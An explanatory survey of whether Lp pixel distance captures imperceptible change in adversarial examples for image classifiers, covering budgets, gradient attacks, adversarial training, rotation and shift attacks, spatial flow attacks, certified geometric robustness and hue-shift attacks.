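# Lp distance and human perception as measures of imperceptible change

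## What is Lp distance, and why did it come to stand for imperceptible change?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although people would still judge it correctly. Most research on them concerns image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Groups led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio described the effect in 2013. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a picture of a panda, changing no pixel value by more than 0.007, and the network GoogLeNet gave the image a different label. Later papers often return to this example.

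A classifier's error on an altered image is interesting only if the image has hardly changed, because a large enough change can make a different answer correct. Researchers therefore need a threat model, a stated set of changes that an attacker may make. Ideally, it would allow only changes that people don't notice, but an attack algorithm may try hundreds of altered versions of every image, too many to test on human viewers. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) explains that human imperceptibility is hard to measure, so researchers usually approximate it with a p-norm, a formula for the size of a list of numbers. The Lp distance between two images is the p-norm of their difference.

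Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write out the standard definition. Take a classifier F, an original image x whose correct class is c, and a changed image x′. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

F(x) = c,  F(x′) ≠ c,  and D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

In a common definition of an adversarial example, the model is right about the original input and wrong about the changed version, and the distance D between the two is at most a budget ε. The distance limit replaces a human judge. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) points out that setting this limit involves two separate decisions, which distance to use and how large a distance still counts as small. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) keeps a wider definition without the limit,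 and observes that recent papers had often narrowed the term to a restricted change of an input that the model already handled correctly.

### Four ways to measure a change

A computer stores a colour picture as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. An image of 32 by 32 pixels is thus a list of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so that one step of an ordinary 8-bit image file is 1/255. Subtract the original from the changed image, value by value, and call the resulting list δ. Its p-norm is

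‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. With p = 2 it is Euclidean length, the straight-line distance of school geometry extended to n dimensions. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and L∞ is simply the largest single change. L0, at the other end, is the number of values that changed at all. (Some papers count pixels instead, so that a pixel with one altered colour channel counts the same as a pixel with three.)

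Suppose an attacker shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255. The largest change to any value is then 8/255, or about 0.031. The Euclidean length of the whole change is 8/255 times the square root of 3,072, or about 1.74. The table compares this change with two others to the same image.

| Change to a 32×32 colour image | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
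| A 5×5-pixel patch by 0.2 | 75 | 15 | 1.73 | 0.2 |
| One value from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The faint overall shift and the patch are nearly the same size in L2 distance. In L∞, the patch is more than six times as large as the shift, and in L1 it is less than a sixth as large. So a reader learns little from "small in Lp distance" without knowing p.

The Lp ball is the set of all images within Lp distance ε of a given original. Under L∞ it is a box, since the attacker may change every value at once, each by up to ε in either direction regardless of the others. Under L2 it is a true ball, so a large change to one value leaves less room to change the others.

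### Where the usual budgets came from

Three image collections are common in this research: MNIST (28×28 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour thumbnails in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand categories). The most widely cited limits on Lp distance come from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard. It sets the limits at 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet.

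These limits describe different sets of images. An attacker who shifts every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within the L∞ limit, but the change has an L2 length about 3.5 times the L2 limit of 0.5. An even shift can be at most about 2.3/255 to stay within that L2 limit. L2 length also grows with the size of the image. An even shift of 4/255 across a 299×299 photograph, which has 268,203 values, has an L2 length of about 8.1.

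The first argument for an L∞ limit was based on the precision of digital images. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an 8-bit image already discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range. A sensor or file format would lose the difference if every pixel changed by less than that, so a classifier should not respond to it. Their ε of 0.007 for ImageNet corresponded to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's rescaling. On MNIST they allowed 0.25 because the digits are essentially black and white, with each pixel meaning "ink" or "no ink", and people read the altered digits without difficulty.

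Later budgets were too large for the hardware argument to justify. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained and tested at 0.3 on MNIST and at 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10. A change of eight steps is not lost when the image is stored, so any claim that it is harmless has to rest on how people see the image. Croce and colleagues say they took their thresholds from the literature, where the aim was to keep the true label the same for every image within the limit. That is a weaker requirement than invisibility, but it also needs evidence from human viewers. Sharif and colleagues looked for a published upper bound on L2 changes that people cannot see and found none.

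Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey one, which no classifier could identify. This sets a hard upper limit on the budget ε. Below that limit, researchers often pick ε arbitrarily and justify it by looking at some examples, according to Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. They instead set ε for each model, dataset and norm, aiming to reduce accuracy to a third of its normal level. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses L1 budgets of 2 and 4 on CIFAR-10 and of 10 and 20 on ImageNet for ordinary classifiers. For classifiers trained to resist attack, it uses budgets as high as 255, chosen so that attacks succeed sometimes but not always. Both procedures make experiments comparable, but they set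 the budget by its effect on the classifier, without regard to human eyesight.

### Why researchers adopted it

The plainest advantage is that an Lp limit makes attacks easy to compute. A neural network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is, and the gradient of the loss tells an attacker, for each value in the image, whether raising or lowering it makes the answer worse. Under an L∞ limit the best move, if the loss were a straight-line function of the input, is to shift every value by the full ε in its harmful direction:

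x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes a single gradient computation. Tiny changes do so much harm because their effects add up across inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the shifts change the output by ε·m·n. For the CIFAR-10 image above, that is about 96 times m, though no single value contributes more than about 0.03 times its weight. The effect grows with the number of inputs, while the L∞ distance stays at ε.

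Real networks are not linear, so a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps. Whenever a step leaves the ball, PGD moves back to the nearest point in it. This projection is easy to compute for the common norms. For L∞, the algorithm clips each value to within ε of the original, and for L2, it shrinks δ until its length is ε. A rule such as "people must not notice" has no gradient or projection that the algorithm could compute.

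A fixed ball also lets different laboratories compare a single number, robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under a stated attack. The RobustBench paper draws on more than 120 evaluations; the top CIFAR-10 model in it classified 92.23% of unaltered images correctly and 66.56% under attack at ε = 8/255. A drawback is that many papers report results for only one threshold. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* found that 12 of 22 robustness papers at three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 did so. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still describes a fixed budget as standard practice. Both papers recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets.

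A precisely defined ball also makes it possible to prove that a model is robust. A failed attack shows only that this attack failed, and Mądry and colleagues wanted a statement about every attack of a given kind. If the loss is small for all images in the ball, no allowed change can fool the model. Computing exact robust accuracy is intractable in general, so researchers bound it. Attacks give an upper bound, and certified methods, which prove that no image in the ball changes the model's answer, give a lower bound. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the ball as a proxy for visual similarity that let the field compare methods quantitatively, and they list certified defences among the advances that a bounded, well-understood problem allowed. They also say that the problem remains largely unsolved even in this simplified form.

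In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) make what is probably the best case for using Lp distance this way, though they concede that the Lp threat model is "highly limited". They argue that without a stated threat model, a defence's claims are either impossible to test or immediately refutable. They also argue that a model that fails against small Lp changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. On this view, robustness within an Lp ball is a minimum standard. The ball does not need to match human vision closely to be useful, but it must contain only images whose correct label is unchanged.

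Attack papers often used pixel norms without evidence that they match human perception. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. Of those 27, 20% assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception well, 50% used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. The sample is small, and researchers may have had reasons they did not state. In one of the most influential attack papers, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) wrote that no distance metric perfectly measures similarity as humans perceive it, and left the search for a good one to future work. They used L0, L2 and L∞ because most existing work had used one of the three.

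Image engineers had already relied on a form of L2 distance for more than fifty years when Wang and Bovik (2009) examined the practice in *Mean Squared Error*. The mean squared error is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of values, and it predicts perceived quality badly. Wang and Bovik explained that engineers still used it because it takes little computation, is easy to optimise, and is conventional. Every paper that reports it gives the next one something to compare against, which saves effort and keeps the measure in use.

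### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses only the absolute differences, |δ₁| to |δₙ|. The result does not depend on where in the picture each difference lies, whether the value went up or down, or what the picture shows.

Lp distance ignores whether each value rises or falls. Adding 8/255 to every value of a thumbnail makes it slightly brighter. Adding 8/255 to some values and subtracting it from the others produces a fine grain or another pattern, depending on the arrangement of the signs. The two changes have identical L0, L1, L2 and L∞ distances. The fast gradient sign method produces the second kind of change, so Lp distance cannot distinguish its attack from a uniform change in brightness. Wang and Bovik compared two altered copies of a photograph, one with a constant added to every pixel and the other with the same constant added with random signs. The mean squared error was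 400 in both, or 20 grey levels per pixel, but the visible damage differed drastically.

To test the role of position, they added random noise to a photograph, then sorted the clean version's pixels by brightness and rearranged the noisy version's pixels in the same way. Reordering both versions identically leaves every Lp distance between them unchanged, but the noise looked much worse in the sorted picture. To test the role of content, they added the same error pattern to two different photographs. The distortion looked mild in the first, whose structure the pattern matched, and far stronger in the second. Even within a single portrait, evenly spread noise looked severe on smooth skin and disappeared in textured areas. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, similarly complains that the Lp norms used in adversarial research treat all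 pixels alike, although edges and salient regions matter more to people.

All images at the same L2 distance from an original lie on a sphere around it, so the distance gives the size of a change but not its direction. Wang and Bovik made six versions of a portrait of Einstein that lie on nearly the same sphere, with mean squared errors between 306 and 313, by stretching the contrast, raising the brightness, adding two kinds of noise, compressing and blurring. The versions differed dramatically in quality. However, these distortions are large by the standards of adversarial research. A mean squared error of 309 is a root-mean-square change of nearly 18 grey levels per pixel, more than twice the CIFAR-10 budget of 8. The examples show that direction matters for large distortions, but tests on people are needed to establish whether it matters at the budgets used in practice.

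### Three senses of "looks the same"

Such tests need a question to put to people, and the literature has at least three in play.

Two images are *indistinguishable* if people cannot tell the changed one from the original when they compare them. Psychologists can check this with an ABX test, in which a viewer sees A and B, then X, and has to say which of the two X is. A changed image is *inconspicuous* if it does not look tampered with when seen alone. Sharif and colleagues give the example of airport security staff who look at a disguised person with no original to compare against. A change is *label-preserving* if people still name the same object, even if they notice the change.

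A change can easily be imperceptible in one sense but not in another. If a photograph of a red car is recoloured blue, anyone who sees both versions will notice the difference, but the blue car looks ordinary and is still a car. Grey specks scattered over a handwritten 3 make it look damaged, but it is still a 3. A 3 neatly redrawn as an 8 looks like an untouched image of a different digit.

Researchers have shifted between these senses, often while using the same word, "imperceptible". The hardware argument of Goodfellow and colleagues concerns indistinguishable images. Mądry and colleagues want the allowed set to capture "perceptual similarity", which could mean several things. Carlini and colleagues base the definition on the assumption that small changes don't alter the true class, which is the label-preserving sense. Borji would drop the distance and count x′ as an adversarial example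 if it has the same correct label as x and the model gets it wrong, however large the change. Borji also quotes Elsayed and colleagues, who call it a common misunderstanding that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition. A budget of 8/255 could preserve nearly every label and still be visible in a side-by-side comparison, so whether it counts as imperceptible depends on which sense the experimenter tested.

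### Necessary and sufficient limits

Whichever sense one picks, a distance limit can fail in two ways, which Sharif and colleagues describe as not being necessary or not being sufficient for similarity. The limit D(x, x′) ≤ ε is *necessary* if every image that looks the same as the original lies within it, and *sufficient* if every image within it looks the same as the original.

If an Lp limit is not necessary for a change to be imperceptible, some images outside the ball look unchanged. The standard example is a slight rotation, which can move an image far outside any usual ball. An attacker who stays inside the ball misses these images, and a defender who guards only the ball has no protection against them. If the limit is not sufficient, the ball contains images that people see as altered, or even as a different object. In user studies, Sharif and colleagues produced such images at distances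 that earlier work had treated as safe. An attacker may then count an attack as successful even though any onlooker would notice the change, and a defender may require the model to give an answer that people would not.

Raising ε admits more visible changes, and lowering it excludes more imperceptible ones. At zero, the limit is sufficient for imperceptibility because the ball holds only the original image, but it excludes every other image that looks the same. At the largest possible distance, the ball holds every image, so the limit is necessary but useless. It is an open question whether any value in between does reasonably well on both counts. Sen and colleagues state the optimistic answer as a hypothesis that, for some p, each image has a threshold below which a typical observer sees no difference and above which the observer does. This allows more leeway than a benchmark does, because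 the threshold can differ between images, while a benchmark applies one ε to all of them.

Croce and colleagues and Rando and colleagues also use the terms "necessary" and "sufficient" when they call robustness within an Lp ball a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness in general. Their claim is about models and Sharif and colleagues' is about pairs of images, but the two are linked. If some image in the ball shows a different object, a model that changes its answer there has made no mistake. It is therefore reasonable to require robustness throughout the ball only if staying within the distance limit is sufficient for the label to stay the same.

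### How adversarial training uses the limit

The link matters most in adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs generated within a chosen threat model. Goodfellow and colleagues made this training practical with their one-step attack, weighting the losses on clean and attacked images equally. On MNIST, it reduced the error rate against that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Mądry and colleagues gave the method its usual form as a problem within a problem. Write θ for the model's adjustable parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The aim is to

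minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in the ball ].

The inner part finds the change within the budget that most increases the model's loss, as an attacker would. The outer part is ordinary training on the resulting images. For CIFAR-10, the training program took each image in a batch, started from a random point near it, ran seven PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, and then adjusted the parameters so that the model would give the resulting image its original label. The repeated steps were essential when the budget was large, because networks trained against the one-step attack learned to handle only its narrow range of patterns and showed no resistance to PGD.

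The label y in the formula belongs to the original image. The training program gives the same label to every x + δ that the attack finds, and nobody looks at those images to check whether it still fits.

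## How can a small rotation or shift be large in Lp distance?

A 32×32 picture has vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternately black and white. If the picture shifts one pixel to the right and the next stripe of the pattern enters at the left, a viewer still sees the same stripes, but black and white have swapped at every pixel. All 3,072 values have changed by the full range from 0 to 1. The two images are as far apart as any two images of this size can be, with an L0 distance of 3,072, an L∞ distance of 1, and an L2 distance of the square root of 3,072, or about 55.4.

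The formula compares only values at the same position, so it doesn't account for the same content still being there, one pixel along. (SSIM, a score that compares small windows of two images, also matches them by position, so it reacts to shifts too.) After a one-pixel shift, each entry of δ is the difference between a pixel and its neighbour, so the distance depends on the contrast between neighbouring pixels. If the stripes are four pixels wide, only one column in four changes, and the L2 distance drops to 27.7, but the L∞ distance is still 1. Even a smooth ramp from black on the left to white on the right changes by 1/31 per column, or 0.0323, which is just over the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and photographs have much sharper edges than that.

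Sharif and colleagues measured how far a slight rotation and shift moved two CIFAR-10 thumbnails in Lp distance. The classifier labeled the transformed dog a "cat" and the transformed horse a "truck". In both cases, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83, about 32 times the usual budget of 0.5, and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87, about 28 times the usual budget of 8/255.

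Raising the budget to include such images would not help. An L∞ budget of 0.87 is well above the hard limit of 0.5, past which the ball includes plain grey. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that a large enough ball might contain the transformed images but loses the constraints that define the transformation. All the rotated versions of an image depend on one number, the angle, so they lie along a curve in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A ball wide enough to hold the curve consists almost entirely of other images, most of them noise.

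### Rotations and shifts as an attack

The dog and the horse came from Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, the most thorough early study of this kind of attack. (They credit Fawzi and Frossard with first noticing, in 2015, that small rotations and shifts fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.) Their attacker chooses three numbers: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. With (0, 0) at the centre of the image, the pixel at (u, v) moves to

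u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

Most pixels land between grid points, so the program blends the values of the four nearest pixels, a method called bilinear interpolation. It fills the empty corners with black. The threat model allows rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet.

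Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of searching this space. Grid search tries all 775 combinations of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, and succeeds if any of them produces an error. Worst-of-10 draws ten settings at random and keeps the one on which the model does worst. Gradient search starts from a random setting and takes 200 steps in the direction that increases the loss. It is similar to PGD but adjusts the three parameters instead of the pixel values. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained models under each search.

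| Accuracy of ordinary models | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Rotation reduced accuracy more than shifting, and the two together reduced it far more than either. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 66.2% under a grid of shifts alone and 24.7% under a grid of rotations alone.

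Accuracy still drops sharply when rotations and shifts crop nothing, or when the gaps they leave are not black. Engstrom and colleagues placed each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and trained new models on these padded images. Grid search still cut accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. When they instead filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model scored 5.4%.

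Models trained against L∞ attacks did no better overall. On MNIST, such a model classified 98.7% of unaltered digits correctly but only 1.2% under grid search, compared with 26% for the ordinary model. Shifts of up to three pixels alone reduced its accuracy to 34.1%, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary model. On CIFAR-10, the L∞-trained model scored 6.0% and the ordinary model 2.8%. When Engstrom and colleagues added L∞ changes to rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up. They conclude that robustness to one kind of change is largely independent of robustness to the other.

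### Why gradient search fails, and what training recovered

Gradient methods are the standard tool for searching an Lp ball, so it is surprising that they fail on rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, 200 gradient steps did slightly less damage than a single random rotation and shift.

A gradient gives only the slope at the current setting. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual images against angle and shift, they found many low peaks. A search that always climbs will stop at the nearest one, even if the model still gives the right answer there. On MNIST there were fewer peaks, but large flat regions gave the search no slope to follow. The angles that fooled the ImageNet models were also scattered, so a model might fail at one angle, classify the image correctly a few degrees further on, and then fail again. Earlier work on Lp attacks found that the peaks in pixel space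 are of similar height, so it hardly matters which one the search reaches. A search over rotation and shift has only three parameters to adjust, which leaves it few ways around a low peak.

The small number of parameters makes a grid search practical. The grid needs 775 runs of the model per image, while a grid with only five levels for each of a thumbnail's 3,072 values would need 5^3,072 runs. But the grid skips every setting between its points, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the table shows.

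Adding randomly rotated and shifted images to the training data raised accuracy under grid search to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, this accuracy rose by only one and a half percentage points, to 32.9%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by ten points.

Engstrom and colleagues therefore adapted adversarial training. For each training image, they drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift and trained on the one with the highest loss. This is a rough version of the inner maximisation of Mądry and colleagues, and it makes training take about six times as long. They combined it with voting, in which the model labels several randomly rotated and shifted copies of the test image and outputs the most common label. Together, the two methods brought accuracy under grid search to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Most of the gain came from the training.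 Voting alone raised the ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 2.8% to 7.9%, and it lowered the ordinary MNIST model's accuracy.

### Is a 30° turn imperceptible?

A 30° turn is plainly visible, even though these attacks are label-preserving and people still see a dog. A defender of Lp distance could reply that such a change should count as large. If "imperceptible" means indistinguishable from the original, the results at 30° are no evidence against Lp distance as a measure of imperceptible change.

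Small rotations and shifts do count against using an Lp ball to define the images on which a model should keep its answer. Carlini and colleagues justify the ball on the grounds that labels stay the same within it, but a rotated picture of a dog also keeps its label and can lie outside the ball. Engstrom and colleagues chose their limits of 30° for rotations and 10% for shifts to keep the images visually similar, but they report no test on viewers, so these limits rest on judgement, as most values of ε do.

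The stricter sense requires much smaller changes. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.5° moves its corners by one pixel and everything else by less. The stripe example shows that a one-pixel movement can produce the largest possible distance. The remaining question is whether such a movement also fools classifiers.

### One-pixel shifts

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that shifting an image by one pixel can greatly change a network's output. Making the same change to every image, one too small to notice, fooled the networks they tested about 30% of the time.

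The stripes also help to explain why. Many networks shrink the image as they process it, for example by keeping every second value. If a network keeps every second column of the stripe picture, the result is solid black or solid white, depending on where the stripes start. Engineers call this aliasing. Real networks filter the image before they discard values, so the effect is milder but still measurable. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a modified VGG-16, an older convolutional network, rises and falls as the image moves, peaking whenever the shift is a whole multiple of the step at which the network discards values. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into square patches, and a shift moves content from one patch into the next.

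Larger training sets have not solved the problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested models including OpenCLIP, which learned from two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, another widely used pretrained model. They cut a 224×224 window out of a 256×256 photograph and moved the window by one pixel, so that one column or row of the scene left the frame and another entered, as when a camera turns very slightly. They used only photographs in which the object stayed fully in view. An attacker who could choose the direction of a one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for 6.5% of images and OpenCLIP's for 14.6%. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the figures were 15.8% and 34.8%.

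In a stricter test, Shifman and Weiss used each model's internal description of an image to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, then checked whether a one-pixel shift changed the match. It did for 38% of images with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP. These numbers probably overstate the problem, because several pictures may match almost equally well, and a tiny change in the description can then reorder them. The label changes are the better evidence. Shifman and Weiss call the shifted images perceptually identical. They don't report testing this on viewers, but few people would notice one missing column out of 224 when the pictures are side by side.

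Their remedy needs no retraining. A simple fixed rule scores every 140×140 window of the image, and the classifier sees only the window with the highest score. After a one-pixel shift, nearly all the same windows are still available, so the rule usually picks the same one and the classifier receives identical input. If the best window is equally likely to be anywhere, then for an n×n image, k×k windows and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the attacker fails with probability at least

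((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

For n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is 91%. In practice, DINOv2 kept its label for 98.8% of images, up from 93.5%, but its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. The guarantee drops to 42% for a shift of nine pixels.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, rebuilt a vision transformer instead. Before each step that discards values, their network removes any detail too fine for the resulting coarser grid to hold, and it uses a form of attention whose output shifts with the image. They let an attacker choose any whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction, with content that left one side re-entering at the other. The original model, XCiT-Small, fell from 82.0% to 70.9% accuracy on ImageNet, while the rebuilt model fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%. The rebuilt model also did best of those they compared when the shifts moved content out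 of view. The changes raised training time from 69 hours to 487.

A model that is robust to shifts may not be robust to rotation. In *What DINO saw* (2026), researchers transformed images, extracted DINOv2's features, reversed the transformation and used the features to label each region of the picture. Shifting the image with wrap-around only lowered the overlap score from 0.762 to 0.760, but a quarter turn lowered it to 0.456. A quarter turn is much larger than any rotation in the attacks above, but it doesn't change which objects are in the picture.

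### Moving each pixel separately

Rotations and shifts move the whole image together, but the attack in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) moves each pixel by its own small amount. The attack, stAdv, searches for a flow field, which assigns two numbers, Δu and Δv, to each pixel. The new value at position (u, v) is the original image's value at (u + Δu, v + Δv), blended from the four nearest pixels when that point falls between them. All the new values therefore come from colours already in the picture.

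Without a further constraint, the attack could scramble the image. Xiao and colleagues therefore minimise

attack loss + τ · Σ √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels p and q. The attack loss falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label that the attacker wants. The second term is the smoothness penalty, and it grows when neighbours move by different amounts. The number τ sets the balance between the two, and in the main experiments it was 0.05. If every pixel moves equally, the penalty is zero. Sliding the stripe picture by one pixel therefore costs nothing under this measure, although it is the largest possible change in Lp distance.

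The stAdv attack succeeded on more than 98% of images against ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. Gradient search worked well here, perhaps because a flow field has thousands of parameters to adjust rather than the three of a rotation with a shift. Against two CIFAR-10 models trained with PGD at an L∞ budget of 8, stAdv succeeded 49% and 32% of the time, compared with 21% and 14% for Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack. The gap was wider on MNIST, where stAdv succeeded 28% to 50% of the time and the pixel attack at most 3%. The comparison is not quite even, because the pixel attack had a fixed budget while stAdv had only a penalty.

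Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers an original photograph and its altered version side by side for two seconds, then asked which looked more realistic. In 2,740 trials, the workers chose the altered version 47.01% of the time, plus or minus 1.96 points. Guessing would give 50%, so people seem to have slightly preferred the originals.

This is good evidence that the altered photographs were inconspicuous, but weaker evidence that they were indistinguishable from the originals, because nobody asked the workers whether the two pictures differed. A person could see a difference without knowing which picture was real. The test also used ImageNet-type images made to fool an undefended classifier. Fooling an L∞-trained model may take a larger distortion, and thumbnails and digits have fewer pixels in which to hide it.

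It is somewhat unclear how smooth the movement is. Xiao and colleagues found that the largest movements were near the edges of objects, sometimes in different directions along the same edge. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that such attacks tend to swap pixels locally where colours change sharply, whatever the value of τ, and do not bend whole shapes. A small movement also changes pixel values most in those places.

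### Proving that a model withstands a rotation

A grid search can miss errors between the grid points. To rule them out, a verifier has to prove that the model gives the right answer at every angle in a range. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this as intrinsically much harder than the same task for Lp balls. In an L∞ ball, each pixel's value stays within a fixed interval. Under rotation, the value follows an irregular curve as the angle changes, because different parts of the picture pass through the pixel's position.

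*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) describes two kinds of guarantee. Probabilistic methods, mostly based on randomised smoothing, give a guarantee that holds with high probability. Deterministic methods give one that always holds and requires no extra computation when the model is in use, but they have been very slow.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe a deterministic method, Super-DeepG, which speeds up an earlier one called DeepG. For each pixel it works as follows:

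1. Compute the pixel's value at a sample of angles, and find the straight line that lies as close as possible below all the sampled values. Do the same from above.
2. Calculate a limit L on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change as the angle changes. Between samples, the curve may dip below the lower line, but L restricts how far.
3. Divide the range of angles into N equal parts and measure the gap in the middle of each. No angle is more than half a part from a midpoint, so the gap can fall below the smallest measured value by at most L times half the width of a part. Move the line by enough to cover that worst case.

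The two lines enclose the pixel's value at every angle in the range. The verifier passes these bounds through the network layer by layer, and certifies the image if the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for any other. Curves are closer to straight lines over short stretches, so splitting the range first helps. For turns of up to 30° on MNIST, Super-DeepG certified 86% of images with 6° pieces and 98% with 1° pieces.

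Most of the recent progress is in speed. The 98% result took 0.4 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG. On CIFAR-10, both methods certified 65% of images for rotations of up to 10°, using a network that classified 74% of the unaltered images correctly, but the time per image fell from 40 minutes to under 8 seconds. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°. These figures can't be compared with those of Engstrom and colleagues, who used different networks and allowed shifts as well as rotations. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) extends the analysis to popular ImageNet classifiers and to rotation, shifting and scaling at once.

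Durand and colleagues extended certification from flat rotations to the motion of a camera in three dimensions, for scenes that are roughly flat, such as road signs and runways. They tested networks from a public verification competition. When the camera rolled by up to 5°, which rotates the picture, they certified 61% of MNIST images and 69% of CIFAR-10 images. When it turned sideways by up to 5°, which also changes the perspective, the rates were 25% and 7%. They certified no traffic sign images, although many of those runs hit the time limit. They also tested a pilot-assistance classifier that detects whether the runway is visible and was trained without any robustness objective. They certified 16% of its test images for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of up to 1°.

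The model may still correctly classify an image that has no certificate, because the bounds enclose more images than the camera could produce, and the proof may fail on one of the extra ones. The 1% figure means that almost no images are proven safe under a 1° rotation, but the share that such a rotation would make the classifier misread could be much smaller than 99%.

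## Which large changes of colour or content are meant to go unnoticed?

Suppose a pixel on a red car has red, green and blue values of (200, 30, 30) on a scale from 0 to 255. Swapping the first and last values gives (30, 30, 200), an equally vivid blue. This changes two of the three values by 170, about 21 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8. If the car fills half of a 32×32 thumbnail, the repainted image is at an L2 distance of about 21.3 from the original, or 43 times the usual budget of 0.5. But the outline, wheels and windows haven't moved, and people still see a car.

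Attacks that make large changes of colour or content are called *unrestricted*. They have no Lp limit in pixel space, but aim for a result that looks natural or keeps its label. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines an unrestricted adversarial example by three conditions. People must give the changed image the same label as the original, the model must misclassify it, and people's average rating of how modified it looks must be within a small tolerance of their average rating for real images.

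A viewer can find an object's new colour plausible and still notice that someone has altered the picture. The blue car is plausible, for example, but the blue may have bled into the road, or the driver's face may have turned slightly green. Several of the papers below present evidence that their colours are plausible as if it showed that nobody would notice the change.

### Shifting every hue at once

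Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, start from shape bias, the psychological finding that people prefer to categorise objects by shape rather than colour. Their attack describes colour by hue, saturation and value (HSV). Hue is a position on the colour wheel, saturation is colourfulness, and value is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. The car's red and blue above differ only in hue.

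The attack makes up to 1,000 tries per image. Each try applies one random shift in hue and one in saturation to every pixel and leaves value unchanged. The first try changes only the hue, and the largest allowed saturation shift grows with each try, because extreme saturation makes a picture look grey or garish. The attack stops at the first image the model misclassifies.

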